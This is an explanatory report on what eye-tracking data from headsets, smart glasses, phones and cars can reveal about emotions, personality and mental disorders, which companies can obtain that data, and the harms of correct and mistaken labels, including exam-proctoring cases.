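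Part of this test took place during everyday activities such as reading news on a phone, but the researchers had chosen the articles and videos for their emotional effect. The result therefore doesn't show whether the glasses can recognise feelings that arise on their own. Most current headsets also record too slowly to use the method. The tremor it measures repeats 40 to 100 times a second, and capturing it takes at least two pictures per cycle, or 200 a second at the upper end. The Meta Quest Pro and HTC Vive Pro Eye record 90 to 120. EmoGaze was also less accurate when people ran, and direct sunlight would overwhelm its infrared cameras.

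### Personality on an errand

*Eye Movements During Everyday Behavior Predict Personality Traits* (Hoppe, Loetscher and colleagues, 2018) came closer to passive recording. The researchers gave students and staff at an Australian university five dollars and asked them to walk across campus and buy something while wearing an eye tracker. Participants' personality traits were measured with questionnaires. From 42 usable recordings, averaging 12.5 minutes, software sorted people it had not been trained on into low, medium or high on five traits. The F1 score was between 40% and 49% for four traits and 31% for the fifth, openness, compared with 33% for guessing.

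That is a weak signal, but nobody had told these people where to look. Jammot and colleagues found an even weaker one in their recordings of films and activities, where the glasses gave an F1 of 0.57, compared with 0.53 for guessing.

*Characterizing Personality from Eye-Tracking* (He, McKay and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures from 25 people who browsed a museum's app on a tablet. The F1 was 73% to 78% when the same people were in the training and test data, and 63% to 74% on new people. But each round of testing on new people included only about five of them, and the scores varied between rounds with a standard deviation of up to 25 points. The app also showed everyone much the same things, whereas people running errands see different things.

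### How many flags are right

The share of flags that are correct (the positive predictive value) depends heavily on how common the condition is among the people tested (the base rate).

According to Huang and colleagues, about 0.3% of people worldwide have schizophrenia. If the relaxation app's 100,000 users are typical, 300 of them have it. Suppose the app worked as well as the 2022 schizophrenia classifier, which had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 85%. It would flag 180 of the 300 and miss 120. It would also flag 15% of the other 99,700 users, which is 14,955 people. Only 180 of the 15,135 people flagged, or 1.2%, would have schizophrenia.

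In the 2022 study, 55% of the flags were right because 30 of the 133 people tested had schizophrenia, a much larger share than among the app's users. Somewhat better software would not help much. With the sensitivity of 58% and specificity of 91% from that classifier's later test, only 1.9% of the app's flags would be right. For half of them to be right at a sensitivity of 60%, the app could wrongly flag only 180 of the 99,700 people without schizophrenia, a specificity of 99.8%.

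Depression is much more common. The table uses the same classifier's sensitivity (55%) and specificity (82%) for depression, with two base rates. The 10% rate is an assumption about a general audience, and the 30% rate is close to the estimates for college students that Borelli, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite in *Detection of Depressive Symptoms in College Students Using Multimodal Passive Sensing Data*.

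| Among 100,000 users | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Share of flags that are right | Risk of a flagged user compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia, 0.3% | 180 | 14,955 | 120 | 1.2% | 4.0 times |
| Depression, 10% | 5,500 | 16,200 | 4,500 | 25% | 2.5 times |
| Depression, 30% | 16,500 | 12,600 | 13,500 | 57% | 1.9 times |

The same arithmetic applies to the phone study. About a third of its days belonged to depressive episodes, and 64% of the flags were right. If only one day in ten belonged to a depressive episode, about 30% of the flags would be right.

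These examples generously assume that the app would be as accurate as software tested on people doing set tasks in a laboratory. But a relaxation app may attract unhappy or anxious people, which would raise the base rate of depression among its users and make a larger share of its depression flags correct.

### Why a company might still want the flags

A doctor would have to examine about 84 flagged users to find one with schizophrenia. Yet a flagged user is four times as likely as the average user to have it. For a rare condition, this factor is roughly the sensitivity (60% here) divided by the share of healthy people wrongly flagged (15%).

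An advertiser can make money from these flags even when most of them are wrong. Suppose 10% of the app's users are depressed, and a company selling a treatment for depression pays to reach 21,700 users. Picking users at random would reach 2,170 depressed people, while picking flagged users would reach 5,500. Three out of four ads would still go to people who aren't depressed, but each dollar would reach two and a half times as many likely customers.

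Insurers also work with averages. If schizophrenia cost an insurer $10,000 a year for each person who had it, the expected cost would be $30 for the average user, $119 for a flagged user and $14 for an unflagged one. Where the law allowed it, the insurer could profit by charging flagged users more, although nearly 99% of them would not have the condition.

A company could also flag fewer people. The 2022 classifier had an AUC of 0.85 for schizophrenia. If the scores of people with and without the condition follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that wrongly flags only 1% of users without it would flag about 1,055 of 100,000 users. Of those flagged, 58 (5.5%) would have schizophrenia, 18 times the rate among all users. The cut-off would miss four in five people with the condition, which would be a serious problem for a clinic but might not matter to an advertiser.

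### What months of recording can fix

The app would record the same people every evening, while most studies record each person once. Whether the repeated recordings help depends on why the software makes mistakes.

In an invented example, the app scores each user every evening, and people with a disorder score one point higher on average than other people. Each person's score varies from evening to evening with a standard deviation of two points, because of the light, tiredness or the scene on the display. People's long-run averages also differ by a standard deviation of one point for reasons unrelated to the disorder. The AUC from a single evening is 0.62. Averaging 30 evenings raises it to 0.75, because most of the evening-to-evening variation cancels out. A full year raises it only to 0.76, and further recording would not improve it because the long-run differences between people remain.

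The rest of the error comes from lasting differences between people, such as age, medication or astigmatism. Recording a user with astigmatism a hundred times would produce much the same mistake each time. In the campus errand study, predictions of openness from the two halves of each walk agreed fairly well (a correlation of 0.64) but were no better than guessing. A vendor that advertises consistent scores has therefore not shown that they are right.

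Repeated recording is more useful for states that come and go, because software can compare a user's recordings with earlier ones. Training on a user's own data might also improve accuracy. EmoGaze's F1 rose from 75.5% to 83.6% when Shen and colleagues also trained it on a tenth of each new wearer's labelled data, about 4.5 seconds. But that data came from the same experiment as the test data, so part of the gain may come from recognising the session.

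Research on other sensors suggests that longer recordings help. *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data* reports on software trained on phone and watch data from 195 depressed people and tested on 50 others. The software predicted the answers to 12 of 15 questions about feelings and motivation better than chance, and generally needed at least two hours of data.

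Comparing a person with their own past can't reveal a condition that was there from the start, such as autism. Other changes, such as a software update or a new medicine, can also look like a change of mood. If a company treats every evening as a separate test, wrongly flags 15% of calm evenings, and the mistakes are independent, 99% of calm users will be flagged at least once within a month.

### Could companies do better than the published studies?

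Kröger and colleagues suspected that companies with access to consumers' eye data could infer more than academics have published. The small scale of academic research gives their suspicion some support. According to *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, a 2026 review, studies that monitor mental health through phones and similar devices have a median of about 60 participants and rarely last more than 12 weeks. Only 2% test their software on a separate group of people.

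More data could also make better methods usable, such as neural networks. Jammot and colleagues tested two kinds of neural network on their 43 people, and both did worse than simpler software. In choosing among nine emotions with data from the glasses, the networks had F1 scores of 0.22 and 0.23, compared with 0.46 for the simpler software. Neural networks usually need many examples, and the researchers expect them to improve if they first learn from large collections of wearable recordings, which a headset maker could have.

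But recordings are useful for this purpose only if the company has labels for some of them. The relaxation app might have 300 users with schizophrenia without the company knowing who they are. Moods are much easier to label. If 1% of the app's users answered one question about their mood each evening, the company would have about 30,000 labelled evenings after a month, while the phone study of depression had 528 labelled days. A company could also get labels from a health questionnaire at sign-up, or from purchases and searches under the same account.

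More labels would not remove every error. *Beyond Detection* suggests that software for detecting mental disorders works less well in mixed groups because people differ in which symptoms they have and how they report them. With enough examples, software could learn several patterns of depression, but it could not correct for users who say they are fine when they are not. A company's software would also start out less accurate than the published figures imply, since many of those figures are too high.

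The argument that more data would improve accuracy is therefore strongest for mood, stress and tiredness, which change often and which users can report themselves. It is weakest for rare disorders that need a clinician's diagnosis. A regulator can infer little about what a company with labelled data from millions of evenings could do from an AUC of 0.71 on 25 phone owners. The regulator should ask the company what labels it holds, how many users they cover, and how the software performed on users whose data the company kept out of training.

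## Who can obtain eye data from headsets, glasses, phones and cars

A company can run a classifier on people's eye data only if it receives that data, and the device maker largely decides whether it does. One headset may give apps a continuous stream of gaze positions, while another with similar eye cameras lets them see only which button the user pressed.

### Following the data

Software on the device turns the camera's pictures of the eyes into numbers such as gaze direction. The operating system uses these numbers itself, for example to draw sharply only the part of the display the user is looking at (foveated rendering). It may also pass them to apps. An app can send them to its developer, who can pass them on to contractors, advertisers or an employer.

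The data usually gets smaller at each step, but not necessarily less sensitive. A tracker that takes 90 samples a second, at 12 bytes each, produces about 1.3 megabytes of gaze data in a 20-minute session. A stress score for the same session fits in one byte, and an insurer would find it more useful. Vendors often promise on-device processing, which means the device analyzes eye data without sending it to a company or an app. A reviewer should ask whether the promise also covers the results, such as a stress score.

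Six questions trace the path:

1. Which sensor records the eyes? It may be an infrared camera pointed at each eye, or an ordinary camera with the user's face in view.
2. What leaves the device? Images, gaze positions, pupil sizes and scores all count, including any in crash reports and usage statistics.
3. What do apps receive, and how precise is it?
4. Which permission controls access? The prompt may mention the eyes or only the camera, and the user may have to agree once or every time.
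5. How long does each recipient keep the data? "As long as necessary" is not a period that anyone can check.
6. For what purposes may each recipient use it under its privacy policy? "Improving our services" could include training a classifier.

The headset maker's answers don't cover the app developer, so the last two questions need an answer from every recipient.

### Headsets

The table shows what ordinary apps can get from six headsets.

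| Headset | What an app can receive | Who allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Vision Pro | The item the user was looking at when selecting it | Nobody can allow more, except for streaming |
| Samsung Galaxy XR | Coarse or fine position and direction of the eyes | The user, for each app |
| Meta Quest Pro | Continuous gaze direction | The user, for the headset and then for each app |
| Varjo XR-4 | Continuous gaze direction | Whoever controls the system settings |
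| Magic Leap 2 | Gaze, pupil size and images of the eye | The user |
| Valve Steam Frame | Gaze direction | To be checked on the headset |

Apple's rule is the strictest. According to Apple's *Eyes, Hands & Privacy* (2025), the Vision Pro does not share eye input with apps, websites or Apple, and it keeps its setup measurements on the device. The rule can also hinder assistive software. In *How do you get continuous eye-gaze coordinates on visionOS?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, someone adapting an eye-typing program for people with severe motor impairments asked for gaze positions. An Apple engineer replied that visionOS, the headset's operating system, does not expose gaze outside the system, and suggested head tracking, which does not help people who can move only their eyes.

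Apple has since made an exception for streaming, in which another computer, in the user's home or in the cloud, runs a game and sends the pictures to the headset. According to Apple's *Foveated Streaming*, from visionOS 26.4 that computer uses the approximate region the person is looking at to send the sharpest picture there. UploadVR's *Apple Vision Pro & Samsung Galaxy XR Get PC VR Foveated Streaming* reported that developers would learn this region. However, according to NVIDIA's *Foveated Streaming Framework*, NVIDIA's streaming software does not pass it on to the game.

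With visionOS 27, which Apple announced in June 2026, other companies can write streaming software that receives approximate eye data. In *Opening gaze data to streamer developers?*, an Apple engineer set out the conditions. Apple reviews each developer's request, the user must agree at the start of every session, and the developer may use the data only for streaming. The software runs separately from the game, with technical restrictions to "help ensure" that eye data does not leave it. The remote computer needs to know roughly where to sharpen the picture, so a reviewer should still ask what data it receives. Apple's notice, dated December 2025, predates both changes, so its statement that apps get no eye input is now too broad.

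Another developer asked for summaries, such as the ratio of fixations to saccades and how long people look at a region, instead of gaze positions. In *Foveated Streaming with CloudXR using KRVR's native PCVR streaming app*, an Apple engineer replied that eye data stays within the streaming protocol. Many classifiers use summaries like these as features, so a company that released them to protect privacy would still reveal much of the information those classifiers need.

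MacRumors' *visionOS 27* (2026) describes new gaze features from Apple itself, including notifications that expand when the user looks at them and a floating orb that starts a conversation with Siri when the user looks at it. Even if the gaze data stays on the headset, the resulting action may leave a record, so a reviewer should ask whether the sender of a notification learns that it was expanded.

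Samsung's Galaxy XR runs Google's Android XR, where apps can request gaze data. Google's *Understand permissions for XR* describes a coarse permission, meant for uses such as animating an avatar, and a fine permission for selecting things by looking at them. An app must request either permission while it is running. According to Google's *XR ANDROID eye tracking*, both permissions give apps the position and orientation of the eyes and a tracking status.

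Google intends the fine permission for precise uses, but Unity's *Eye tracking and foveated rendering* states that foveated rendering on Android XR requires it too. A game developer who only wants smoother graphics must therefore ask for access to precise gaze data, and the user can't tell from the request whether the developer will also analyse it.

Apps might also get eye data through camera permission. Before the headset's launch, SamMobile (2025) reported that, according to a Google spokesperson, an app with access to the front camera gets a video of the user's avatar, generated from tracking data that can include the eyes. If the avatar copies the user's gaze, a video-calling app gets a rough version of that gaze without eye-tracking permission. The headset also has an iris sensor for confirming the wearer's identity, according to VR & AR Wiki's *Samsung Galaxy XR*. Android's permissions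 control what apps get, but finding out what Samsung and Google keep requires reading their privacy policies.

Meta stopped selling the Quest Pro in early 2025, but many people still have one, and Meta's *Eye Tracking Privacy Notice* (2025) is unusually specific. The headset analyses the eye images and then deletes them. What remains is an estimate of where the eyes are looking, which Meta calls "abstracted gaze data". This can leave the headset in three ways:

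- If the user gives one of Meta's own apps access, Meta may process the gaze data on its servers, for example to animate an avatar's eyes in a multiplayer app.
- If the headset crashes, the report it sends to Meta may contain recent gaze data and the user's calibration. Meta keeps these reports until it no longer needs them to provide the service, or until the user deletes the account. For shared work headsets, Meta sets a limit of 90 days.
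- If the user gives another company's app access, that app receives the gaze data in real time, and the developer's own privacy policy then applies.

Meta also collects statistics on how well the tracking works. If users agree to share additional data, it collects more about how they use the headset, including eye tracking, to personalise their experience and improve the product. If a friend borrows the headset, the software may process the friend's eye data too unless the friend turns the feature off.

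Meta forbids developers to use gaze data in ways its Developer Data Use Policy doesn't allow, and those who break the policy can lose access, according to an older Meta paper on the Quest Pro. But Meta states that it doesn't control how other companies' apps use, store or share the data. Once a Quest Pro user has tapped "allow", they depend on the developer to follow the policy and on Meta to catch violations that happen on someone else's server. Apple's protection is mainly technical, because most apps never receive the data.

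The Varjo XR-4 is a professional headset that works with a PC. According to *EyeSpy* (Maynard, Amjad and colleagues, 2026), it gives apps relatively raw gaze data and does not require each app's user to consent to foveated rendering. Varjo's developer tools can also supply pupil size. Businesses use headsets like this for training and simulation, so the wearer is often an employee whose employer controls the computer, the settings and the recordings. The wearer's answer to a consent prompt would therefore explain little about who can obtain the data.

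Magic Leap, which makes augmented-reality headsets for businesses, separates the kinds of eye data more clearly. On the Magic Leap 2, apps need one permission for gaze and another for pupil size, according to the company's developer documentation. Access to the eye cameras requires the user's consent, according to Magic Leap's *Eye Tracking*. Images of the eye are the most revealing eye data because developers can reanalyse them later with better software. Magic Leap has a transparency policy for apps that send eye data off the headset, and one of its examples is sending pupil sizes to a server.

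Valve, the company behind the games store Steam, launched the Steam Frame headset in September 2026 at $1,059 (Wilde, 2026, *Monday-morning surprise*). It has two cameras just above the wearer's eyes, according to PC Gamer's *Foveated streaming is the genius tech behind Valve's Steam Frame*. The cameras make it possible to send the sharpest image to the spot where the wearer is looking. UploadVR reports that this is always on when the headset streams games from a PC. Apps can obtain gaze data through a standard interface, which is named in Valve's *Steamworks Documentation* for developers. A buyer can check whether the headset asks permission first by installing an app that uses eye tracking.

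### Gaze without a permission

Maynard and colleagues estimated where people were looking from data that apps can read without a gaze permission, with average errors of 1.1° to 4.4°. The errors were smallest in a desktop simulation and about 2.9° to 4.4° on the Quest Pro and the Varjo XR-4.

An error of 3° is about 10 cm at two metres. That is accurate enough to tell which of several posters in a virtual room someone keeps looking at, but not which part of a face. The estimates contain no pupil sizes and were too infrequent to follow individual saccades, so they would be of little use to most of the classifiers for stress or schizophrenia. But what someone looks at can be revealing by itself, for example if an app displays advertisements for debt relief. Maynard and colleagues did not try to infer anything about the participants from the estimates.

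They did not test the Vision Pro either, but they argue that a headset like it is exposed because it uses gaze for foveated rendering and lets apps read the same sort of data. Refusing a gaze permission still helps because it withholds the precise gaze stream. Regulators should not treat the lack of a gaze permission as proof that an app can't learn where its users look.

### Glasses

Most camera glasses on sale have outward-facing cameras. These show which way the head is turned and record the scene, which would help to interpret eye data, but they do not record the eyes. The safeguards that Google announced in November 2026 for its smart glasses are typical in that they concern what is in front of the wearer. *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a recording light, software that hides bystanders' faces and limits on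 how Google uses the images.

*Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) cites market research showing that shipments of smart glasses without displays rose by 210% from 2023 to 2024. The best-known of these, the Ray-Ban Meta glasses, have no eye-tracking sensor. Smart glasses that do track the eyes, including Tobii's Pro Glasses 3 and Pupil Labs' Neon, are mostly sold to researchers. Meta's Project Aria glasses, which Jammot and colleagues used to study emotion, also have eye cameras, but Meta supplies them to research partners instead of selling them in shops.

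JINS MEME, a Japanese brand of glasses first sold in 2015, detects blinks and eye movements without an eye camera, using electrodes that touch the nose and the skin between the eyes. The frames look like ordinary glasses. A device's specification should mention any eye sensor. Other signs are small infrared lights around the lenses and a setup step in which the wearer looks at dots. Google's permissions page covers glasses as well as headsets, so a maker could add eye tracking to Android glasses under the same coarse and fine permissions.

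### Phones and laptops

Phone apps usually get eye data through the camera permission. The prompt doesn't mention eyes, but an app that can photograph the user's face can crop out the eyes, as PupilSense did. On iPhones with Face ID, Apple's face-tracking tools can also give an app with camera permission an estimate of gaze direction, so the developer doesn't have to build a tracker.

Since 2024, iPhones have had an accessibility setting that lets people control the phone with their eyes. Apple says the phone processes the eye data itself and does not share it. Apps receive the resulting taps as they would taps from a finger.

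Websites can also track gaze if the user lets the browser use the webcam. The WebGazer library runs in the browser, so the video does not have to leave the computer, but a website can send the gaze positions to its server. The indicator light shows only that the camera is on, not whether the site is using it for a video call, gaze tracking or both.

A company that records video interviews or therapy sessions could run a classifier on the footage of people's eyes years later, even if it had no such plan when it recorded them. Dark or heavily compressed video is often too poor for measuring pupils, but it may show blinks and long eye closures. For phones and laptops, a reviewer should therefore ask about every recording of the user's face, even if the product doesn't involve eye tracking.

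### Cars

A driver-monitoring camera usually sits on the steering column, behind the wheel or near the mirror, and uses infrared light so it works at night. Software estimates which way the driver is facing, whether their eyes are on the road and how long their eyelids stay closed. General Motors uses such a camera to check that drivers are watching the road while its Super Cruise system steers. These cameras are spreading partly because EU law requires new cars to warn distracted drivers.

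The simplest design keeps everything in the car: the software analyses each picture, sounds a warning if necessary and discards the picture. But the car can still store a record that it gave a drowsiness warning at 2:14 a.m., along with its speed and location. Buyers can ask the carmaker whether it stores warnings and whether the car sends them anywhere over its mobile connection.

Some carmakers also collect video. Tesla has told owners that images from its cabin camera stay in the car unless the owner turns on data sharing, in which case the car may send Tesla short clips after an event such as a crash. The owner makes that choice even when someone else is driving.

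Commercial fleets can obtain eye data more directly. Samsara, Lytx and Motive sell employers driver-facing cameras that can send them a clip when the software classifies a driver as distracted or drowsy. The clip carries the driver's name or can easily be matched to it, and by design it goes to the employer, the recipient with the most power over the driver.

Car data can also reach companies that drivers don't expect to have it. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of selling records of hard braking, speeding and late-night driving, which insurers used in setting prices. Those records did not come from cameras, but a log of drowsiness warnings would fit into the same kind of file and interest the same buyers.

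### The relaxation app

The relaxation app's developer might answer the six questions in one of these two ways:

| Question | App that dims the forest | App that scores stress |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The headset's inward-facing cameras | The headset's inward-facing cameras |
| What leaves the headset | Nothing | One score each evening, with the account name |
| What the app receives | How far the eyelids are closed | Gaze, and pupil size where available |
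| Permission prompt | "To adapt to your mood" | "To adapt to your mood" |
| How long the developer keeps it | It keeps nothing | Until the user deletes the account |
| Allowed purposes | Dimming the scene | "Personalising and improving our services" |

The headset limits what an app could be doing with eye data. On the Vision Pro, the app can't get a gaze stream. On the Quest Pro, it can get gaze but not pupil size, so a stress score would have to rely on fixations and saccades, for which the evidence in everyday use is weaker. On the Magic Leap 2, a request for pupil size would strongly suggest that the developer wants to measure arousal or effort.

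An app that dims the display when the user gets sleepy needs to detect drooping eyelids and doesn't really need gaze data. On the Quest Pro and Galaxy XR, eyelid data is mainly grouped with facial expressions, which have their own permission. A developer who requests fine gaze data to detect sleepiness should be able to explain why.

Reviewing an app only at launch may not be enough. Once a user has granted it access to gaze data, the developer could replace a dimming feature with stress scoring in an update, and the headset might never prompt the user for permission again.

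## What harm the recordings and the labels can do

If the relaxation app's schizophrenia flags reached an insurer, they would reveal the illness of 180 users and wrongly label 14,955 others as having it. Although most of the flags are wrong, flagged users are still more likely than average to be ill, so a company has a reason to act on them. A vendor who answers privacy complaints by saying the software is too inaccurate to be invasive overlooks the users it flags correctly. More accurate software would reveal the illness of more users, though it would mislabel fewer.

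The evidence for these harms is uneven. Students have faced penalties over where they looked during an exam. The harms from correct labels are mostly predictions, although companies have already used other kinds of data in similar ways.

### When the label is right

A correct label can reveal a condition that the user has told nobody about or doesn't know they have. Many autistic people, for example, reach adulthood without a diagnosis. If the relaxation app showed everyone the same film of people talking, its developer might be able to infer from a user's eye movements that they are autistic, even if the user doesn't know. Experiments make this plausible, but they don't show that any company has done this to its customers.

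Companies could also use eye data to reach people at weak moments. Hosfelt and Shadowen (2020), writing at the browser maker Mozilla, give two hypothetical examples in *Privacy Implications of Eye Tracking in Mixed Reality*. Advertisers who know that a user is anxious could exploit this by claiming that a deal is about to run out. They also point out that pupils widen with uncertainty, so a seller could notice a shopper wavering and improve the offer at that moment.

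Meta has shown interest in a milder use. In January 2022 the Financial Times reported on the company's virtual reality patents, one of which covered a headset that tracks facial expressions and would "adapt media content" in response, according to Silicon UK's *Meta Patent Filings Reveal Metaverse Business Model Plans*. HotHardware's *Facebook Explores Eye Tracking Tech To Monetize The Metaverse, Creeped Out Yet?* quotes Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, as saying that the company would not sell eye-tracking data to advertisers but would need data "to understand whether people engage with an advertisement or not". Later that year, Gizmodo noted that the Quest Pro's eye tracking notice did not mention marketing but allowed Meta to "personalise your experiences".

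A patent doesn't prove that a company uses the invention, and no company is publicly known to have chosen advertisements by a mood it read from someone's eyes. Clegg's version needs only a record of whether the gaze landed on the advertisement, which headsets can supply fairly well. But after a few months, such records could show that a user lingers on advertisements for sleeping pills. A promise not to sell the data wouldn't stop a platform from using that information, because it can keep the data and charge advertisers to reach the user.

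The platform may not need a label. If its software shows a loan offer to people whose eyes behave like those of earlier borrowers, it could pick out anxious users without being designed to detect anxiety. Open Rights Group's *Profiling by Proxy* (2025) describes this problem in Meta's ordinary advertising data, where stand-ins for a protected trait undermine the rules against using the trait itself. The group also calls the evidence that targeting increases sales inconclusive, which is a reason not to overstate this harm.

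The closest real precedent involves teenagers' activity on Facebook rather than their eye movements. A leaked 2017 company document described how Facebook could tell when young users felt "insecure" or "worthless". Facebook replied that it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state.

The most serious consequence of a correct label would be exclusion from a job, a loan or insurance. Here too, the argument for expecting this relies on other kinds of data, chiefly the driving records that General Motors allegedly sold. If a lender or employer rejected someone because of an eye-based score, that person would probably never learn why, so a lack of complaints would be weak evidence that this wasn't happening.

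### When the label is wrong

The best-documented cases come from exam monitoring. In February 2022 a 17-year-old student at Broward College in Florida took a biology exam at home while software from the company Honorlock recorded her through her laptop camera. According to The New York Times' *Accused of Cheating by an Algorithm* (2022), Honorlock flagged her. Her professor reviewed the video and wrote that she had frequently looked "down and away from the screen" before answering. She got a zero and a warning on her record.

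The evidence she received was a 50-second clip. In it she looks down after reading each of four questions, once for as long as ten seconds, and answers none of them. She told the college that she looks down to think. The clip can't show whether she was thinking or reading notes.

According to Honorlock, its software looks for extra faces or a face that disappears, and the professor, rather than the software, drew the conclusion from the student's gaze. The newspaper also ran images from the recording through Rekognition, the Amazon software that Honorlock used to find faces. Rekognition returned 99.9% confidence that the face was sad and 59% confidence that the student, a young woman, was a man. An app that stored those two results would have recorded an unverified mood and the wrong gender. The student said that she now tries "to become like a mannequin during tests", and this kind of self-monitoring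 also harms people the software never flags.

Companies that sell exam monitoring answer that people make the decisions. Honorlock and Proctorio both say that the instructor and the school decide. But instructors often don't check the results. ProctorU found that they opened only 11% of the flagged videos, and it stopped selling flags without a review by its own staff. The digital rights group EFF cites a University of Iowa audit in which 14% of faculty members were analysing the results they received from Proctorio. Many unopened videos probably led to no accusation, so these figures don't measure how many students were harmed, but they do show that human review was a weaker safeguard than the companies suggest. At Broward College the professor did watch the video, but it was too ambiguous to settle whether the student had cheated.

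Students who look around or fidget more than others run a higher risk of being wrongly flagged for cheating. Truthout's *Surveillance tech is wrongly accusing disabled students of cheating on tests* reports that at Miami University in Ohio, Proctorio, which tracks gaze and treats looking away from the screen as suspicious, flagged students with ADHD symptoms as potential cheaters. Government Technology quotes a test taker who was afraid to take the bar exam because she was born with a condition that makes her eyes move uncontrollably. *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (2025) describes people being wrongly suspected of cheating because they fidget or stim, which means making the repetitive movements that many autistic people use to calm themselves. Monitoring can increase the behaviours the software flags, because it makes some students more anxious and anxiety makes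 them fidget and stim more.

Suppose students without ADHD look away from the screen an average of 10 times in an exam and students with ADHD 16 times, with a standard deviation of 5 in both groups. These numbers are invented, except that the 60% gap comes from Fujieda and colleagues' video test. Software that flags everyone who looks away more than 18 times would flag about 5% of students without ADHD and 34% of students with ADHD, even if nobody cheats.

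Proctorio says that claims about its exclusion of such students are based on opinion. It cites a nursing lecturer at the University of Tampa who saw students with ADHD focus better and score higher when they took monitored exams in a place they had chosen. The lecturer may well be right, but a student can do better at home than in an exam hall and still be flagged more often than other students. Comparing the share of honest students the software flags in each group would settle the dispute. Proctorio accepts that some face and gaze detection algorithms are less accurate for people of colour.

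Students flagged by exam software can face penalties far worse than a zero. In *Mazile v. Larkin University Corp*, heard in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, a pharmacy student with ADHD and anxiety alleged that her university expelled her after ExamSoft's software flagged her remote exams. In 2024 the judge sent her claims against ExamSoft to private arbitration, because she had accepted its terms by ticking a box before the exam, and dismissed her claims against the university. The judge did not rule on whether the flag was right, or say in the account of the facts what triggered it. The case is therefore evidence of what a flag can lead to, but not of a gaze tracker's mistake.

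In 2021, Amazon delivery drivers in the United States complained that cameras in their vans had wrongly marked them as distracted when they looked at a side mirror, which careful drivers do often.

Office monitoring is widespread, but there are no well-known cases of an employer inferring moods or disorders from employees' eyes. *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes employers that track task completion and appointment lengths and can access the cameras on work laptops and phones. It also cites a university investigation which found that common monitoring programs had shared workers' names and email addresses with hundreds of data brokers and technology companies without clearly disclosing it. If a program also labeled a worker "inattentive", it could share that label in the same way, and the label could reach the worker's next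 employer.

### How eye data differs from clicks and location

People don't decide to widen their pupils the way they decide to click, and they make most saccades without noticing. A shopper who hesitates and buys nothing leaves few clicks, but a recording of their eyes may show the hesitation.

Eye data also accumulates without any action by the user. Abdrabou, Ozdel and colleagues note in *From Gaze to Data* (2025) that a website might ask for consent once and keep tracking users long after they have forgotten that they agreed.

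Location data is continuous too, and it can be just as sensitive. Anyone who sees that a phone spends an hour at a psychiatric clinic every Tuesday can infer a lot about its owner's health. But the owner can work that out and leave the phone at home, or prove they were elsewhere if the record is wrong. People cannot feel that their saccades are landing on unusually conspicuous parts of a picture, and a user who wants to dispute the resulting label has nothing to check it against and cannot prove that their eyes moved normally.

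Heart rate data from a watch and voice recordings raise many of the same privacy problems as eye data. A data protection officer could ask of any sensor whether people control what it records, whether it ever stops recording, and whether people could guess what the data reveals.

### What people in the United States and Germany accept

*The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios* (Bozkir, Bühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey about augmented reality, which adds digital images to the user's view of the real world. The researchers recruited 525 people each in the United States and Germany, and analysed answers from 504 and 511 of them respectively. Participants imagined an assistant app, on glasses and on a phone, that could determine 11 things about them from the data it collected. They rated their comfort from 1 (very uncomfortable) to 5 (very comfortable),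 with 3 as neutral. The researchers randomly varied who received the data, how long the app kept it, and whether the scenario described a helpful use, an unhelpful one or none.

The table shows the average comfort for six of the 11 when the app ran on glasses.

| What the app could determine | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual preference | 1.96 | 1.81 |
| Personal identity | 2.05 | 2.04 |
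| Depression | 2.34 | 2.11 |
| Heart condition | 2.51 | 2.42 |
| Stress | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Alertness | 2.82 | 2.93 |

None of the 11 reached neutral in either country, and the answers for phones were much the same. People were more comfortable when the use helped them and less comfortable when other people, especially colleagues, could see the data. For depression, sharing with work contacts cut the odds of a more comfortable answer by about 74% compared with data that stayed on the device. Sharing with the public cut them by 58%, and sharing with the app company's employees by 37%.

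Sending the data to the app's cloud made almost no difference to how comfortable participants were, although it lets a company run its own classifier. The question about the device did not explicitly say that the data stayed there, so some participants may have missed the contrast. Keeping data for a month instead of a day made no clear difference, but keeping it indefinitely made people less comfortable about depression and stress.

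Germans were less comfortable than Americans with most of the 11, though the gaps were small. The German group was less representative, with an average age of 30 compared with 44 in the American group. Few participants had ever owned augmented reality glasses, and people don't always act on the concerns they report. Most important for interpreting the results, the survey described an app that "can determine" a user's depression, so the answers concern correct labels. People might feel differently about an app that was usually wrong. Bozkir and colleagues recommend telling users how likely an inference is, as well as that it is possible.

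### Whether the benefits justify the recording

Eye tracking has many benefits, some of which depend on the same inferences that create the risks. A video test could shorten the long wait for an autism diagnosis. People who can't use their hands can navigate and type by gaze, although strict privacy rules like the Vision Pro's can make this harder. Warning drivers when their eyelids droop could prevent crashes.

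None of these uses requires an app to collect eye data in the background for its own purposes. Parents take a child to a clinic, where a clinician checks the result. Eye typing requires tracking where someone looks while they type, but not keeping a record afterwards. Bozkir and colleagues argue that users should be able to accept one use, such as signing in with their eyes, and refuse another, such as targeted advertising. They also warn that an app that looks helpful may exist mainly to collect data for sale.

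The driver's choice isn't the only consideration in cars. Many drivers never asked for the camera, and its warnings also protect pedestrians and other road users, whose interests count too. But a warning protects them when it sounds, and sending an insurer a log of every warning adds little to their safety.

Background screening for illness is harder to dismiss, because it could reach people who would never see a doctor. Even if only a quarter of its depression flags were right, some people would still want a private suggestion to talk to someone. An app could screen users who ask for it and show the result only to them. If the relaxation app's developer instead computes and keeps the same flag without telling users, they risk exposure and a false label and get no help.

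## What the law forbids, requires and leaves open

The relaxation app's developer would almost certainly break the law in the European Union by secretly flagging users for depression. In the United States, legality would depend mostly on where each user lived and how that state defines health or neural data. An assessor has to classify the data and the depression label before asking whether anyone may compute the label.

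### Personal, biometric or health data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable person. Gaze positions stored under an account name clearly qualify. Deleting the name may not exempt them, because software can often recognise people from their eye movements alone.

The GDPR gives extra protection to special category data, which includes health data and biometric data used to identify someone. A company may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. An iris scan that unlocks a headset is therefore protected as biometric data, but a recording of the same eyes used only to compute a stress score is not.

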